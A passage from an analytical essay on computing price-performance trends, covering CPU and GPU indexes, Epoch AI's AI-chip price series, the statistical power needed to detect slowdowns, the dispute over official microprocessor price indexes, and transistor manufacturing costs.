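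The peer-reviewed article, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), gives yet another date, saying that the decline "has slowed since 2010, but not earlier." Hampton's summary, *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (2023), mentions both a slight slowdown around 2010 and one since 2015. Coyle and Hampton wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s, and the answer is much the same whether the break came in 2010 or 2015. But the date matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether progress was slowing before AI Impacts' data begin in 2011. Other researchers can test different dates using the CPU and GPU series that Coyle and Hampton deposited as *Research data supporting "21st century progress in computing"*.

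### Combining CPUs and GPUs

A break in CPU progress matters less if people are moving their work to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton therefore built indexes that combine the two. They had no data on how much computing people did on each kind of chip, so they tried three sets of weights. In two, GPUs had 1% of the weight in 2006, and their share grew by either 10% or 30% a year. In the third, the weights followed the share of GPUs in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The rates below are again in orders of magnitude a year.

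| Index | GPU weight at the end | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 0% | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| Slow growth in GPU use | 5% | 0.091 | 0.019 |
| TOP500 shares | 45% | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| Fast growth in GPU use | 50% | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| GPUs only | 100% | 0.142 | 0.081 |

If GPU use grows slowly, a tenfold gain after 2015 takes 54 years. If it grows quickly, the gain takes 12 years and the slowdown almost disappears. The index with fast growth also improves slightly faster after 2015 than either CPUs or GPUs alone. This can happen because a shift toward the cheaper kind of chip lowers the average cost, even in a year when neither kind improves.

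The effect is much larger with the alternative dates. Between 2017 and 2022, CPUs and GPUs each improved by about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year, while the index that assumes fast growth in GPU use improved by 0.127. About half of the index's progress came from the assumed shift between chips. People who move work to GPUs do get such a gain, but its size here depends on an assumption about usage that nobody has checked.

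### How chip generations create false slowdowns

Epoch AI's 2026 series does have data on what people bought. It covers 24 AI chips, and for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 it calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold).

This is an average weighted by spending. A chip that accounts for half the money spent in a quarter gets half the total weight, so the H100 counts for far more than a chip that hardly anyone bought.

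The fitted trend is 49% annual growth in price-performance after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, faster than in any of Epoch AI's 2022 trends, although TPP includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and FP32 figures do not. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, shows the switch.

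| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

By mid-2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for about 70% of spending, and average performance per dollar could not improve much while buyers kept choosing the same product. An analyst who had only the figures up to then would have concluded that a tenfold gain took about 40 years. Within months, Nvidia was selling large numbers of GB200s, which offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

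Growth may have been slowing again when the series ended. The average rose by 22% in the second quarter of 2025 but by only about 2% in the fourth, when most of the spending already went to Blackwell chips. A series that began in late 2025 could look almost flat until the next generation of chips arrived, even if the long-run rate of progress had not changed.

If price-performance doubles with each generation and stays flat in between, the steps can distort the slope of a line drawn from the first point to the last by almost as much as a twofold price error at one end. Over two years, such an error amounts to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, enough to make price-performance that doubles every two years look flat. The distortion shrinks as the series gets longer.

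*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes a similar argument about a longer cycle. According to the paper, each kind of hardware improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a trend fitted to recent years covers only one kind and misses the long-run acceleration. But the paper's curve implies that price-performance now doubles every 0.93 years, while even Epoch AI's unusually fast 2026 series gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Longer windows reduce the risk of mistaking a pause for a slowdown, but they don't justify a rate faster than any of the recent series shows.

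Epoch AI's price assumptions also make the steps sharper. It prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, but holds every other chip at one price throughout, so the data leave out any discounts on old stock or extra charges during shortages. Most of these chips have no official retail price, so Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid from reported deals, executives' statements and order values. The prices cover only the chip or its module, while Epoch AI's earlier series for leading GPUs also included a share of the server's cost.

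Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so Epoch AI prices the chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Google's TPU v6e comes out at 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. But the assumption hardly affects the trend, as a line fitted only to the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of 48% a year.

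The interval of 36% to 66% probably understates the uncertainty about long-run growth. Epoch AI calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 12 quarters, which can't show how the estimate would change if the series had started or ended at another point in the Blackwell transition. The estimate also depends on the method, since growth averages about 40% a year when calculated from the first and last quarters alone, compared with 49% for the fitted line.

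The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 somewhat supports the higher figure, because it also works out to 49% a year and spans several generations. But it uses the same measure and compares only two chips.

The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%, which doesn't reflect what buyers paid in 2026.

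### How many years of data a test needs

How many years of data an analyst needs to detect a bend depends on how far apart the two rates are and how widely the chips scatter around the trend line. For example, doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years correspond to growth of 0.120 and 0.086 orders of magnitude a year, a difference of 0.034. This is roughly the difference between Cotra's assumption and the slower progress of the 2010s.

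The formula for random price errors applies to this scatter too. With a scatter of σ orders of magnitude and m chips a year for T years, it gives a standard error for the slope of about

3.5 × σ ÷ (√m × T^1.5).

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with the usual 5% test, the difference has to be 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for T gives

T = [2.8 × 3.5 × σ ÷ (0.034 × √m)]^(2/3).

The interval around Epoch AI's 2022 trend implies a scatter of about 0.55, so a GPU's performance per dollar typically differs from the trend line by a factor of 3.5. The data contain about 30 GPUs a year. With these values, T = 9 years.

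This assumes the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the analyst must estimate both rates from equally noisy data, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 times as large, and each side of the break needs about 12 years of data. The table adds two other cases. In one, GPUs of the same generation are so similar that four provide only as much information as one. The other uses the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, whose scatter is about 0.20 in the fit that Del Sozzo and colleagues report.

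| Data | Scatter | Chips a year | Years needed if the old rate is known | Years needed on each side of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 0.55 | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| All GPUs, four counting as one | 0.55 | 7.5 | 15 | 19 |
| Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year | 0.20 | 1 | 15 | 19 |

Using only the fastest chips reduces the scatter, but leaves so few chips that the analyst needs more years of data than with the full sample.

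Coyle and Hampton had about nine years of GPU data before their break and less than seven after it. With their standard error of 0.023, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope of about 0.064. They estimated a change of 0.061, from 0.142 to 0.081. The test could detect a large slowdown, but would usually miss a change in doubling time from 2.5 years to 3.5. Significant estimates from a test with this little power also tend to be too large, so the true slowdown may have been milder than they estimated.

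The data AI Impacts had in 2017 cover an even shorter period, six years. If they had the same scatter and the same number of chips per year as Epoch AI's, the 95% margin around the fitted slope would be about ±0.046. The PassMark rate of 0.083 would then be statistically compatible with the 75-year baseline of 0.125, but the 25-year baseline of 0.25 would still be far outside the margin.

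## Reading official chip price indexes

Coyle and Hampton's CPU figures show slower progress after 2005 and again after 2015. The official US price index for microprocessors, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published as part of the Producer Price Index (PPI), showed a much sharper slowdown. The PPI tracks the prices that American producers receive. The rates below come from Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), and the times for a tenfold improvement treat each fall in the index as a gain in price-performance.

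| Period | Yearly fall in the official index | Implied tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1995 to late 1999 | 50.5% | 3.3 years |
| Late 1999 to early 2005 | 47.8% | 3.5 years |
| Early 2005 to late 2007 | 37.7% | 4.9 years |
| Late 2007 to late 2011 | 10.8% | 20 years |
| Late 2011 to early 2015 | 3.0% | 76 years |

The bureau stopped publishing the index in 2015, apparently over confidentiality. By then economists disagreed about whether the slowdown was real or came from how the bureau compared old chips with new ones.

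### How a matched-model index works

The official index was a matched-model index, which follows the prices of identical products. To calculate one, a statistician goes through four steps.

1. List the chips on sale in both of two neighbouring periods, and ignore the rest.
2. Divide each chip's later price by its earlier price.
3. Average these ratios.
4. Multiply the averages for successive periods together to get a long series.

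The method compares each chip's price only with that same chip's earlier price, so nobody has to decide how much better a new chip is than an old one. It works if prices of the chips already on sale fall when a better chip arrives. The example below shows what happens when a chip twice as fast arrives at the same price.

| | First year | Second year, old chip stays at $300 | Second year, maker cuts old chip to $150 |
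|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip, speed 1 | $300 | $300 | $150 |
| New chip, speed 2 | not yet on sale | $300 | $300 |
| Lowest price per unit of speed | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The price of speed has halved in both cases, but the index falls only if the maker cuts the price of the old chip.

The same problem can arise with AI chips. Based on Epoch AI's price estimates, a matched-model index of Nvidia's H100 would have fallen by only about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, and would not have counted the improvement in value when the GB200 arrived.

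### How a hedonic index works

A hedonic index also uses chips that were on sale in only one of the periods. The analyst fits a regression to all the prices together, for example

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × later + error

where "later" is 1 for prices from the second year and 0 for prices from the first. The coefficient b measures how steeply prices rise with performance among chips on sale in the same year. The coefficient d measures how the price of a given level of performance changed between the years, and e^d is the ratio of the later price to the earlier one. Repeating this for each pair of years and multiplying the ratios gives the index.

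Suppose a maker launches a chip of speed 1 at $300 and one of speed 0.5 at $150. The next year it launches a chip of speed 2 at $300 and one of speed 1 at $150. A regression on the four launch prices gives b = 1 and e^d = 0.5, so the index correctly halves.

If the two older chips stay on the price list at their old prices, and the analyst includes them in the second year's data, the index falls by only 19%. A hedonic index can therefore have a milder form of the matched-model problem, depending on how the analyst treats old chips. The index also depends on how the analyst measures quality, the subject of most of the dispute.

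### The case that prices kept falling

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the official index had gone wrong because Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, had largely stopped cutting the prices of its older chips. Intel cut list prices within four quarters of release for every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

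The economists also made a simple argument that needs no regression. If quality-adjusted prices had stayed flat while chips improved, each new chip would have cost more than its predecessor. Instead, the average list price of new chips with SPEC benchmark scores fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. Their average launch price was $511 in 2000–2004 and $210 in 2010–2013. For chips without scores, it fell only from $198 to $170, but even an unchanged price for a faster chip means that performance got cheaper.

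Their regression has the form given above, with three design choices:

- They fitted each pair of neighbouring years separately, so that the value buyers put on performance could change over time. They had too few chips to fit each year alone.
- They measured quality with a single SPEC score, the geometric mean of a chip's integer and floating-point results. Clock speed had been a good guide to performance until it stopped rising around 2004. After that, Intel improved its chips by adding cores (separate processing units) and by redesigning them.
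- They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip.

The last choice guards against two possible problems with list prices. Intel may have given large buyers discounts that grew as chips aged, so that the flat list prices no longer reflected what those buyers paid. Or the flat prices may have been real and buyers largely stopped buying the old chips, in which case a regression that counts every listed price equally would give too much weight to chips that hardly anyone bought. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Intel does not release transaction prices for individual chips.

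SPEC scores existed for 177 of the chips, about half of those on Intel's lists. The table shows the yearly fall in price with different measures of quality and different sets of prices.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, first-year prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Chip characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
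| Chip characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

In their 2015 working paper, Byrne and colleagues gave slightly different figures for 2008 to 2013. They estimated that chip prices fell 43% a year, compared with 8% in the official index.

All five indexes fell fast before 2004, when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips. In 2009–2013, leaving out the older prices raises the measured fall from 27% to 42%. Using the SPEC score instead of characteristics such as clock speed and the number of cores has a larger effect, raising the measured fall from 14% to 42%.

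Byrne and colleagues thought the regressions on chip characteristics probably showed slower price declines because they missed improvements in quality. The regressions implied that quality did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, although scores on SPEC, the industry's standard benchmark, rose every year. The researchers thought it much less likely that the benchmark was wrong or that buyers had stopped caring about performance.

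Their own series varies more from year to year than the averages show. Converted to percentages, its coefficients give falls of 35% in 2009–10, 64% in 2010–11, 36% in 2011–12 and 22% in 2012–13. Without 2010–11, the average fall would be 32%. The 2012–13 fall is the smallest in the whole series.

### Flamm's price indexes

Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, had collected Intel's price lists for two decades. He fitted a hedonic regression to each of 162 pairs of neighbouring months between January 1996 and July 2014, using every desktop chip on the lists, however old.

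His equation contains a dozen characteristics, including a chip's normal and maximum clock speeds, number of cores, cache (fast memory on the chip), memory bandwidth, power use and built-in graphics. It also includes a dummy variable for each chip architecture (the basic design shared by a family of chips), which is 1 for chips in that family and 0 for all others. This gives each family its own price level. The equation explains 96% of the variation in prices on average, compared with about 45% for the SPEC regressions of Byrne and colleagues.

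Flamm also collected weekly prices from internet retailers between 2001 and 2010. The table gives the yearly fall in each of his indexes and in the official one.

| Period | Hedonic, list prices | Matched-model, list prices | Hedonic, retail prices | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 1998 – Dec. 2001 | 71.5% | 64.0% | no data | 56.8% |
| Dec. 2001 – Apr. 2004 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 47.1% |
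| Apr. 2004 – Jan. 2006 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 4.6% | 25.2% |
| Jan. 2006 – Jan. 2009 | 35.4% | 31.5% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Jan. 2009 – Nov. 2010 | 13.3% | 6.2% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Nov. 2010 – July 2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | no data | 4.2% |

Prices fell slowly in 2004–2006, faster again in 2006–2009 and very slowly after 2010. The faster decline began in 2006, the year Intel responded to competition from AMD by replacing its Pentium 4 line with the Core 2 Duo. Flamm concluded that the slowdown was real and found supporting evidence in memory prices, processor speeds and manufacturing costs.

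The architecture dummies are a serious weakness in this index. Suppose the old chip stays at $300 and the new chip, twice as fast at the same price, has a new architecture. The dummy for that architecture absorbs the whole difference between the chips, so the regression estimates the price change over time from the old chip alone. The result is no change, as in the matched-model index. New models within an existing architecture still affect the index, but the arrival of a new architecture does not affect it directly.

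Flamm defends the dummies partly because each architecture uses one manufacturing technology, so the dummies also capture differences in cost. But if a new technology lets Intel sell the same performance for less, a price index should show the saving, and controlling for the technology removes it. This may be why his hedonic and matched-model indexes are so close after 2010, when list prices rarely changed.

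### The argument about omitted variables

Flamm thought the steady fall of over 40% a year was most likely an artefact of omitted variables. A chip's price depends on what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs. Cache, cores and working extra features all add to the cost, and chips with similar SPEC scores can have different amounts of each. If these characteristics are correlated with the score and the regression leaves them out, the coefficient on the score will include part of their effect, which distorts the estimate of how prices changed over time.

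He illustrated this with a simulated market in which the price of every chip falls by $10 after allowing for its characteristics, while clock rates rise by 500 units. A regression with enough characteristics recovers the $10 fall, but one that uses only speed gives a fall of $75. An extra unit of clock rate adds $4.00 to a chip's price, but in the speed-only regression the coefficient on speed is $4.13, because it includes part of the price of a turbo feature that costs a lot and adds little speed. Over 500 units, the extra 13 cents adds $65 to the estimated fall.

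The simulation shows that the bias can exist, but not that it is large enough to matter. An average chip in the simulated market costs about $8,600, so the error is less than 1% of the price. Flamm had to explain a much larger gap, between a yearly fall of 42% and one of 3.5%.

He also showed that a chip's architecture and five other characteristics explain about 99% of the variation in SPEC scores, but their weights differ greatly between tests. Doubling the number of cores raises the integer speed score by about 5% but raises the integer rate score, which measures many tasks running at once, by about 75%. A single fixed score therefore can't represent every buyer's work. But the architecture terms capture much of the progress from one generation to the next, and in his price equation the same terms absorb that progress, so the equation misses it.

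### Hidden discounts

If Intel gave growing discounts on older chips, list prices would understate the fall in what buyers paid. Flamm tested for this by comparing list and retail prices for 163 chips from 2000 to 2010. As a chip aged, its retail price fell by about 7% a year relative to its list price, and that rate did not change significantly after 2006. So shops do not seem to have discounted older chips more steeply once list prices flattened.

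Byrne and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that Intel could give large computer makers discounts that small buyers did not get. Flamm accepts that retail prices don't rule this out. His retail data also end in 2010, just as price cuts were becoming rare.

Large buyers received discounts. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. Evidence from a European antitrust case suggests that, before 2006, large computer makers paid well below list price even for Intel's newest chips. If Intel reduced those discounts afterwards, an index of launch prices would exaggerate the later fall in what these customers paid. Hidden discounts could therefore bias Byrne and colleagues' preferred index in either direction.

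Flamm also objects to using only first-year prices because Intel usually sells most units of a chip after its first four quarters. An economist acting for Intel told the European Commission that production volumes are low for the first three to five quarters. First-year prices may therefore give too much weight to chips that Intel was not yet selling in large numbers.

### The statistics bureau's tests and its new method

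*A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018), by two Bureau of Labor Statistics economists, repeats Byrne and colleagues' regression on first-year prices and then adds other measures of quality. The table covers 2009 to 2013.

| Measures of quality in the regression | Yearly fall in price | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | 45% | 65% |
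| SPEC rate score | 30% | 84% |
| Both scores and seven characteristics | 9% | 96% |

Three Intel chips show why the speed score is a poor guide to price. The i3-6100, i7-4790K and i7-5960X have almost the same speed scores, 73, 71 and 72, but cost $117, $339 and $999. Their rate scores differ much more, at 132, 183 and 328, mainly because the chips have two, four and eight cores. Byrne and colleagues wrote that the rate score gave "very similar" results to the speed score. Sawyer and So later found a large difference, and neither team reports anything that explains the disagreement.

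Sawyer and So also ran all 512 possible regressions using their nine measures. The average fall was 14% a year, and no other combination gave a fall as fast as the speed score alone. The range of results shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of measures, but the average is weak evidence for 14%. A quarter of the regressions include neither SPEC score, and most of the rest share the same few characteristics, so they are not independent estimates.

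Standard statistical tests strongly supported including the extra characteristics. Those tests, like the share of variation explained, measure how well a regression fits the prices of individual chips. A regression can fit those prices very well and still give a wrong estimate of how much chips improved from one generation to the next.

The coefficients suggest that this happened in the regression with nine measures. In three of its four pairs of years, a chip that scores 10% higher on both SPEC tests, with the same cores, clock speeds and other characteristics, has an estimated price 1% to 3% lower. In those pairs, then, the estimated price does not rise when a better design does more work per clock cycle. Intel's pricing could easily produce this result. If Intel launches each new generation at the last one's prices and leaves the older chips' list prices unchanged, the data will seem to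 show that buyers pay nothing for the improvement.

The method the bureau adopted in January 2018 still relies mainly on chip characteristics. For each pair of quarters, the analysts fit a price regression that always includes a PassMark score, since many cheap chips have no SPEC score. A program chooses among seven characteristics by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the data, fitting each candidate regression to the rest, and checking how well the regression predicts the prices set aside.

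The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) said it would re-estimate the model every quarter, so the chosen characteristics can change. Later that year, it extended hedonic adjustment to laptop chips (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Notebook Microprocessors*, 2018).

Sawyer and So applied this method to earlier years. With their new estimates for desktop chips, the official microprocessor index would have fallen by 39% between January 2009 and March 2015, instead of 31%. Desktop chip prices alone fell by about 26% a year until the end of 2010, then by 6% to 7% a year until 2017. The slowdown still appears when one method is used throughout, although that method probably undervalues new designs in every period.

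The bureau did adopt something close to one idea from Byrne and colleagues. It leaves out chips more than 15 months old, which reduces the influence of unchanged prices (Adams and Sawyer, 2024, *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*).

### Two ways to read the same regression

Part of the dispute comes from the question each index answers. In a hedonic regression, a line relates price to performance, and the line moves from one year to the next. An analyst can measure the move as the fall in price at a given level of performance, which depends on d alone. The alternative is to measure the gain in performance at a given price. Setting the two prices equal in the regression gives

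gain in ln(performance) = −d ÷ b.

If b is 1, as in the earlier example, the two measures are equivalent. Byrne and colleagues' regressions put b close to 1 until 2003 but between 2.1 and 4.0 after that. When b is 2.6, a typical value in the later years, a chip with twice the performance costs six times as much, so even a modest improvement in performance implies a large fall in the price of last year's performance.

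The next table applies the formula to their published coefficients for each pair of years and averages the results.

| Period | Yearly fall in price at a given performance | Yearly gain in performance at a given price | Tenfold time for performance at a given price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 42% | 51% | 5.6 years |
| 2004–2009 | 46% | 28% | 9.3 years |
| 2009–2013 | 42% | 23% | 11 years |

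The regressions that seem to show no slowdown therefore imply that the performance the same money could buy grew considerably more slowly than before. This measure is usually more relevant to a forecaster who wants to know how much computing a budget will buy. Someone with a large job can often divide it among many ordinary chips instead of paying six times as much for one twice as fast. The price at a given performance matters more to a buyer who needs one fast processor.

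The gain at a given price also depends less on the benchmark, because dividing by b removes most of the difference between the speed and rate scores. Sawyer and So's coefficients for 2009–2013 give a gain of 23% a year with the speed score and 24% with the rate score, although the corresponding falls in price were 45% and 30%. The speed score produces a steeper price line, partly because it doesn't reflect the extra cores in expensive chips, so Flamm was right that leaving out characteristics can exaggerate the fall in price.

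A gain of 23% a year means the price of a unit of performance falls by about 19% a year. Coyle and Hampton found the same average for CPUs from 2005 to 2015, but they also used SPEC scores, so the two results are not fully independent.

Single years strongly affect these averages. Excluding 2000–01 lowers the first period's gain from 51% to 31% a year, and excluding 2010–11 lowers the last period's from 23% to 15%. The slowdown appears either way, but its size is uncertain and the data do not point to a sudden break.

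### What Intel sold at the same price

Tracking the performance of chips within a fixed price range is a check that needs no regression. Adams and Sawyer report the average PassMark scores of the desktop chips on Intel's lists at the start of 2009 and the end of 2019.

| Price range | Early 2009 | Late 2019 | Yearly gain | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200–$299 | 3,484 | 11,221 | 11.5% | 21 years |
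| $300–$399 | 4,221 | 13,712 | 11.6% | 21 years |

These figures don't require a choice of characteristics and avoid the problem of unchanged prices for old chips, but they still rely on list prices and one benchmark. A gain of 11.5% a year at the same price means that the price of a given level of performance fell by about 10% a year. That is incompatible with an official index that fell by only 3% a year, unless progress was unusually slow from 2011 to 2015. The figures also show much slower progress than the 23% a year implied by the SPEC regressions for 2009–2013. Those regressions give a gain of only 9% for their final pair of years, 2012–13, so the difference between the two sources may reflect slower progress later in the decade.

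The same paper shows that a matched-model index can miss a price fall entirely. None of the 79 desktop chips that stayed on Intel's list between the third and fourth quarters of 2017 changed price, so a matched-model index would have shown no change. But Intel also added twelve new chips, which cost about 27% less than the existing ones after adjustment for their characteristics. The hedonic indexes fell by only about 2%, because they average the new chips with a much larger number of old ones. Whether 2% or 27% better describes the change for buyers depends on how many of them bought the new chips.

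Byrne and colleagues were therefore right that the official index exaggerated the slowdown, and they explain convincingly how it did so. Their stronger conclusion, that prices kept falling as fast as before, depends on measuring the fall at a given level of performance. Flamm was right that progress slowed, but his figure of 3.5% a year after 2010 is probably too low, for much the same reason as the official one. A tenfold gain in desktop chip performance at a given price seems to have taken roughly six to nine years at the rate of the early 2000s, and about two decades at the rate of the 2010s.

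### The data that would decide the matter

Intel's quarterly records of prices and sales for each chip, split between large and small buyers, would settle most of the remaining questions. If large buyers paid less and less for chips as they aged, a matched-model index of the prices actually paid would fall fast, and the flat list prices would have been misleading. If they paid the list price but stopped buying old chips soon after new ones arrived, an index weighted by sales would move towards the first-year results of Byrne and colleagues. If old chips kept selling steadily at full price, that would support the slower indexes, because many buyers would not have got the better value of the new chips.

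Analysts could make some progress by using existing price lists to compare the performance of chips sold at the same price from the 1990s to the present. They could use one benchmark, or link several through chips that have scores on more than one. Nobody in this dispute has reported such a comparison. It would show whether the performance gain at a given price slowed gradually or in steps. It could also include AMD's chips, which are missing from both Flamm's data set and that of Byrne and colleagues.

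## Checking against the cost of making chips

A price index for Intel's chips reflects both what a chip costs to make and what Intel charges for it. Manufacturing figures measure only the cost and don't depend on retail prices or FLOP/s ratings, so a wrong price or a new benchmark can't make them show a false slowdown. If the cost of making a transistor had kept falling at its old pace, the slow decline in chip prices would look suspicious.

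This check is imperfect because few chipmakers publish their costs, and those that do want to impress investors. Designers can also get more computing out of the same transistors, so price-performance can improve for years while transistors get no cheaper.

### Cost per transistor

Flamm breaks the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ number of transistors)

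Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and "good silicon" is the area of a wafer taken up by chips that work. Each new technology node used to shrink the smallest features on a chip by about 30%, so a transistor took up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The first part of the formula rose slowly because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of processing over more silicon. Cost per transistor therefore roughly halved with each node. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, which implies that cost per transistor fell by 21% a year at first and almost 30% a year later.

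Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers, 300 mm across, around 2002, at the 130 nm node. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers by the 22 nm node, which it reached in 2012, but no chipmaker introduced them. The table shows the figures Intel gave investors in 2015, which Flamm read off a chart. All values are relative to the 130 nm node.

| Year | Node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
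|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At 22 nm, for example, processing cost 1.93 times as much per unit area, but a transistor needed only 9% of the area, so each transistor cost about 0.18 times as much (1.93 × 0.09, allowing for rounding). Over the 12 years, cost per transistor fell by 0.080 orders of magnitude a year, a rate of tenfold every 12.5 years. If it had halved every two years, it would have fallen tenfold in 6.6 years.

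Intel used figures like these to argue that Moore's law still held, but Flamm has several reasons to doubt them. One is that they conflict with the figures Intel showed investors in 2012. Cost per transistor fell 8.9-fold between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes in the 2012 version, but only 3.8-fold in the 2015 version.

The two versions also show different trends. In the first, costs fall by about 30% a year until late 2007 and 18% a year after that. In the second, they fall by 12% to 18% a year until 2012, then faster, by 19% a year.

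Flamm also found it odd that area per transistor in the 2015 version shrank by 38% at five nodes in a row. Averages from real chips would vary more, so he suspects Intel worked from a long-run trend. He thinks Intel probably also switched from the density of its actual processors to a theoretical density that leaves out the extra space needed for wiring.

Intel forecast that its next node, 10 nm, would cut costs by a further 41%. That would have been about 15% a year if the node had launched in late 2017 as planned. The first chips shipped in 2019, so even if Intel was right about the size of the cut, costs fell by less than 10% a year.

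### Why designers and Intel disagreed

Companies that design chips but pay foundries to make them described a worse situation. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Many designers said transistors had become more expensive below 28 nm, and a marketing director at Samsung's foundry said the same of its 14 nm node.

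Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node. They launched 28 nm graphics chips in 2011 and did not move to a smaller node until 2016. AI Impacts' GPU data cover nearly the same years, so the slow progress in them has a plausible physical cause.

Flamm attributes the disagreement to Intel making far more copies of each design. A factory needs a set of photomasks, which work like stencils, to print circuits on a wafer. A set costs the same whether it prints a hundred wafers or ten thousand. The table uses Flamm's cost ranges and adds the mask cost per wafer for a large and a small production run.

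| | 130 nm, in 2001 | 14 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Set of masks | $450,000–$700,000 | $10–18 million |
| Processing one wafer | $2,500–$4,000 | $6,225–$9,960 |
| Masks per wafer, 5,000 wafers | $90–$140 | $2,000–$3,600 |
| Masks per wafer, 500 wafers | $900–$1,400 | $20,000–$36,000 |

Masks cost less than processing at 130 nm, even for a small run, but at 14 nm the masks for a small run cost several times as much as everything else in the factory.

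Design costs have a similar effect. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at 14 to 16 nm. A $270 million design adds $270 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million, but $2.70 in a run of 100 million. Intel shipped perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, and sold scores of models made from a single design. Its costs could therefore keep falling at nodes where a small designer's costs rose.

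Scale does not explain everything, because large designers complained too. Later evidence on transistor costs also conflicts. Or-Bach, a chip executive, argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm, and later reported that Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's analysis shows that 100 million gates (each a small group of transistors) cost more than they did at 28 nm in 2012.

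*Defying Moore*, a study of the economics of AI chips, gives lower costs. The next table compares its estimates, relative to 12 nm, with the product of its wafer prices and areas, as in Flamm's formula.

| Node | Wafer price | Area | Price × area | Transistor cost in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
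| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The last two columns should match but don't, perhaps because the study combines figures from two sources, or because some circuits shrink less than others. Or-Bach notes that SRAM cells, which store data on the processor itself, stopped shrinking at 5 nm.

In the study's figures, the cost of a transistor fell 57% between 16 nm and 3 nm. TSMC, the largest foundry, took about seven years to move between those nodes, so the cost fell at a rate of roughly tenfold every 19 years. Nearly all of the fall came by 5 nm, and the step from there to 3 nm saved only 4%. The study's figures and Google's therefore differ for the years after 2012, but neither set shows costs halving with each node.

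Quality-adjusted prices for finished wafers were already falling more slowly before the complaints began. An index by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, which Flamm reproduces, shows them falling 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010. Coyle and Hampton mention a more reassuring index by Byrne and others, which measures chip output by counting transistors and shows a milder slowdown from the late 2000s than official statistics do.

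### The end of Dennard scaling

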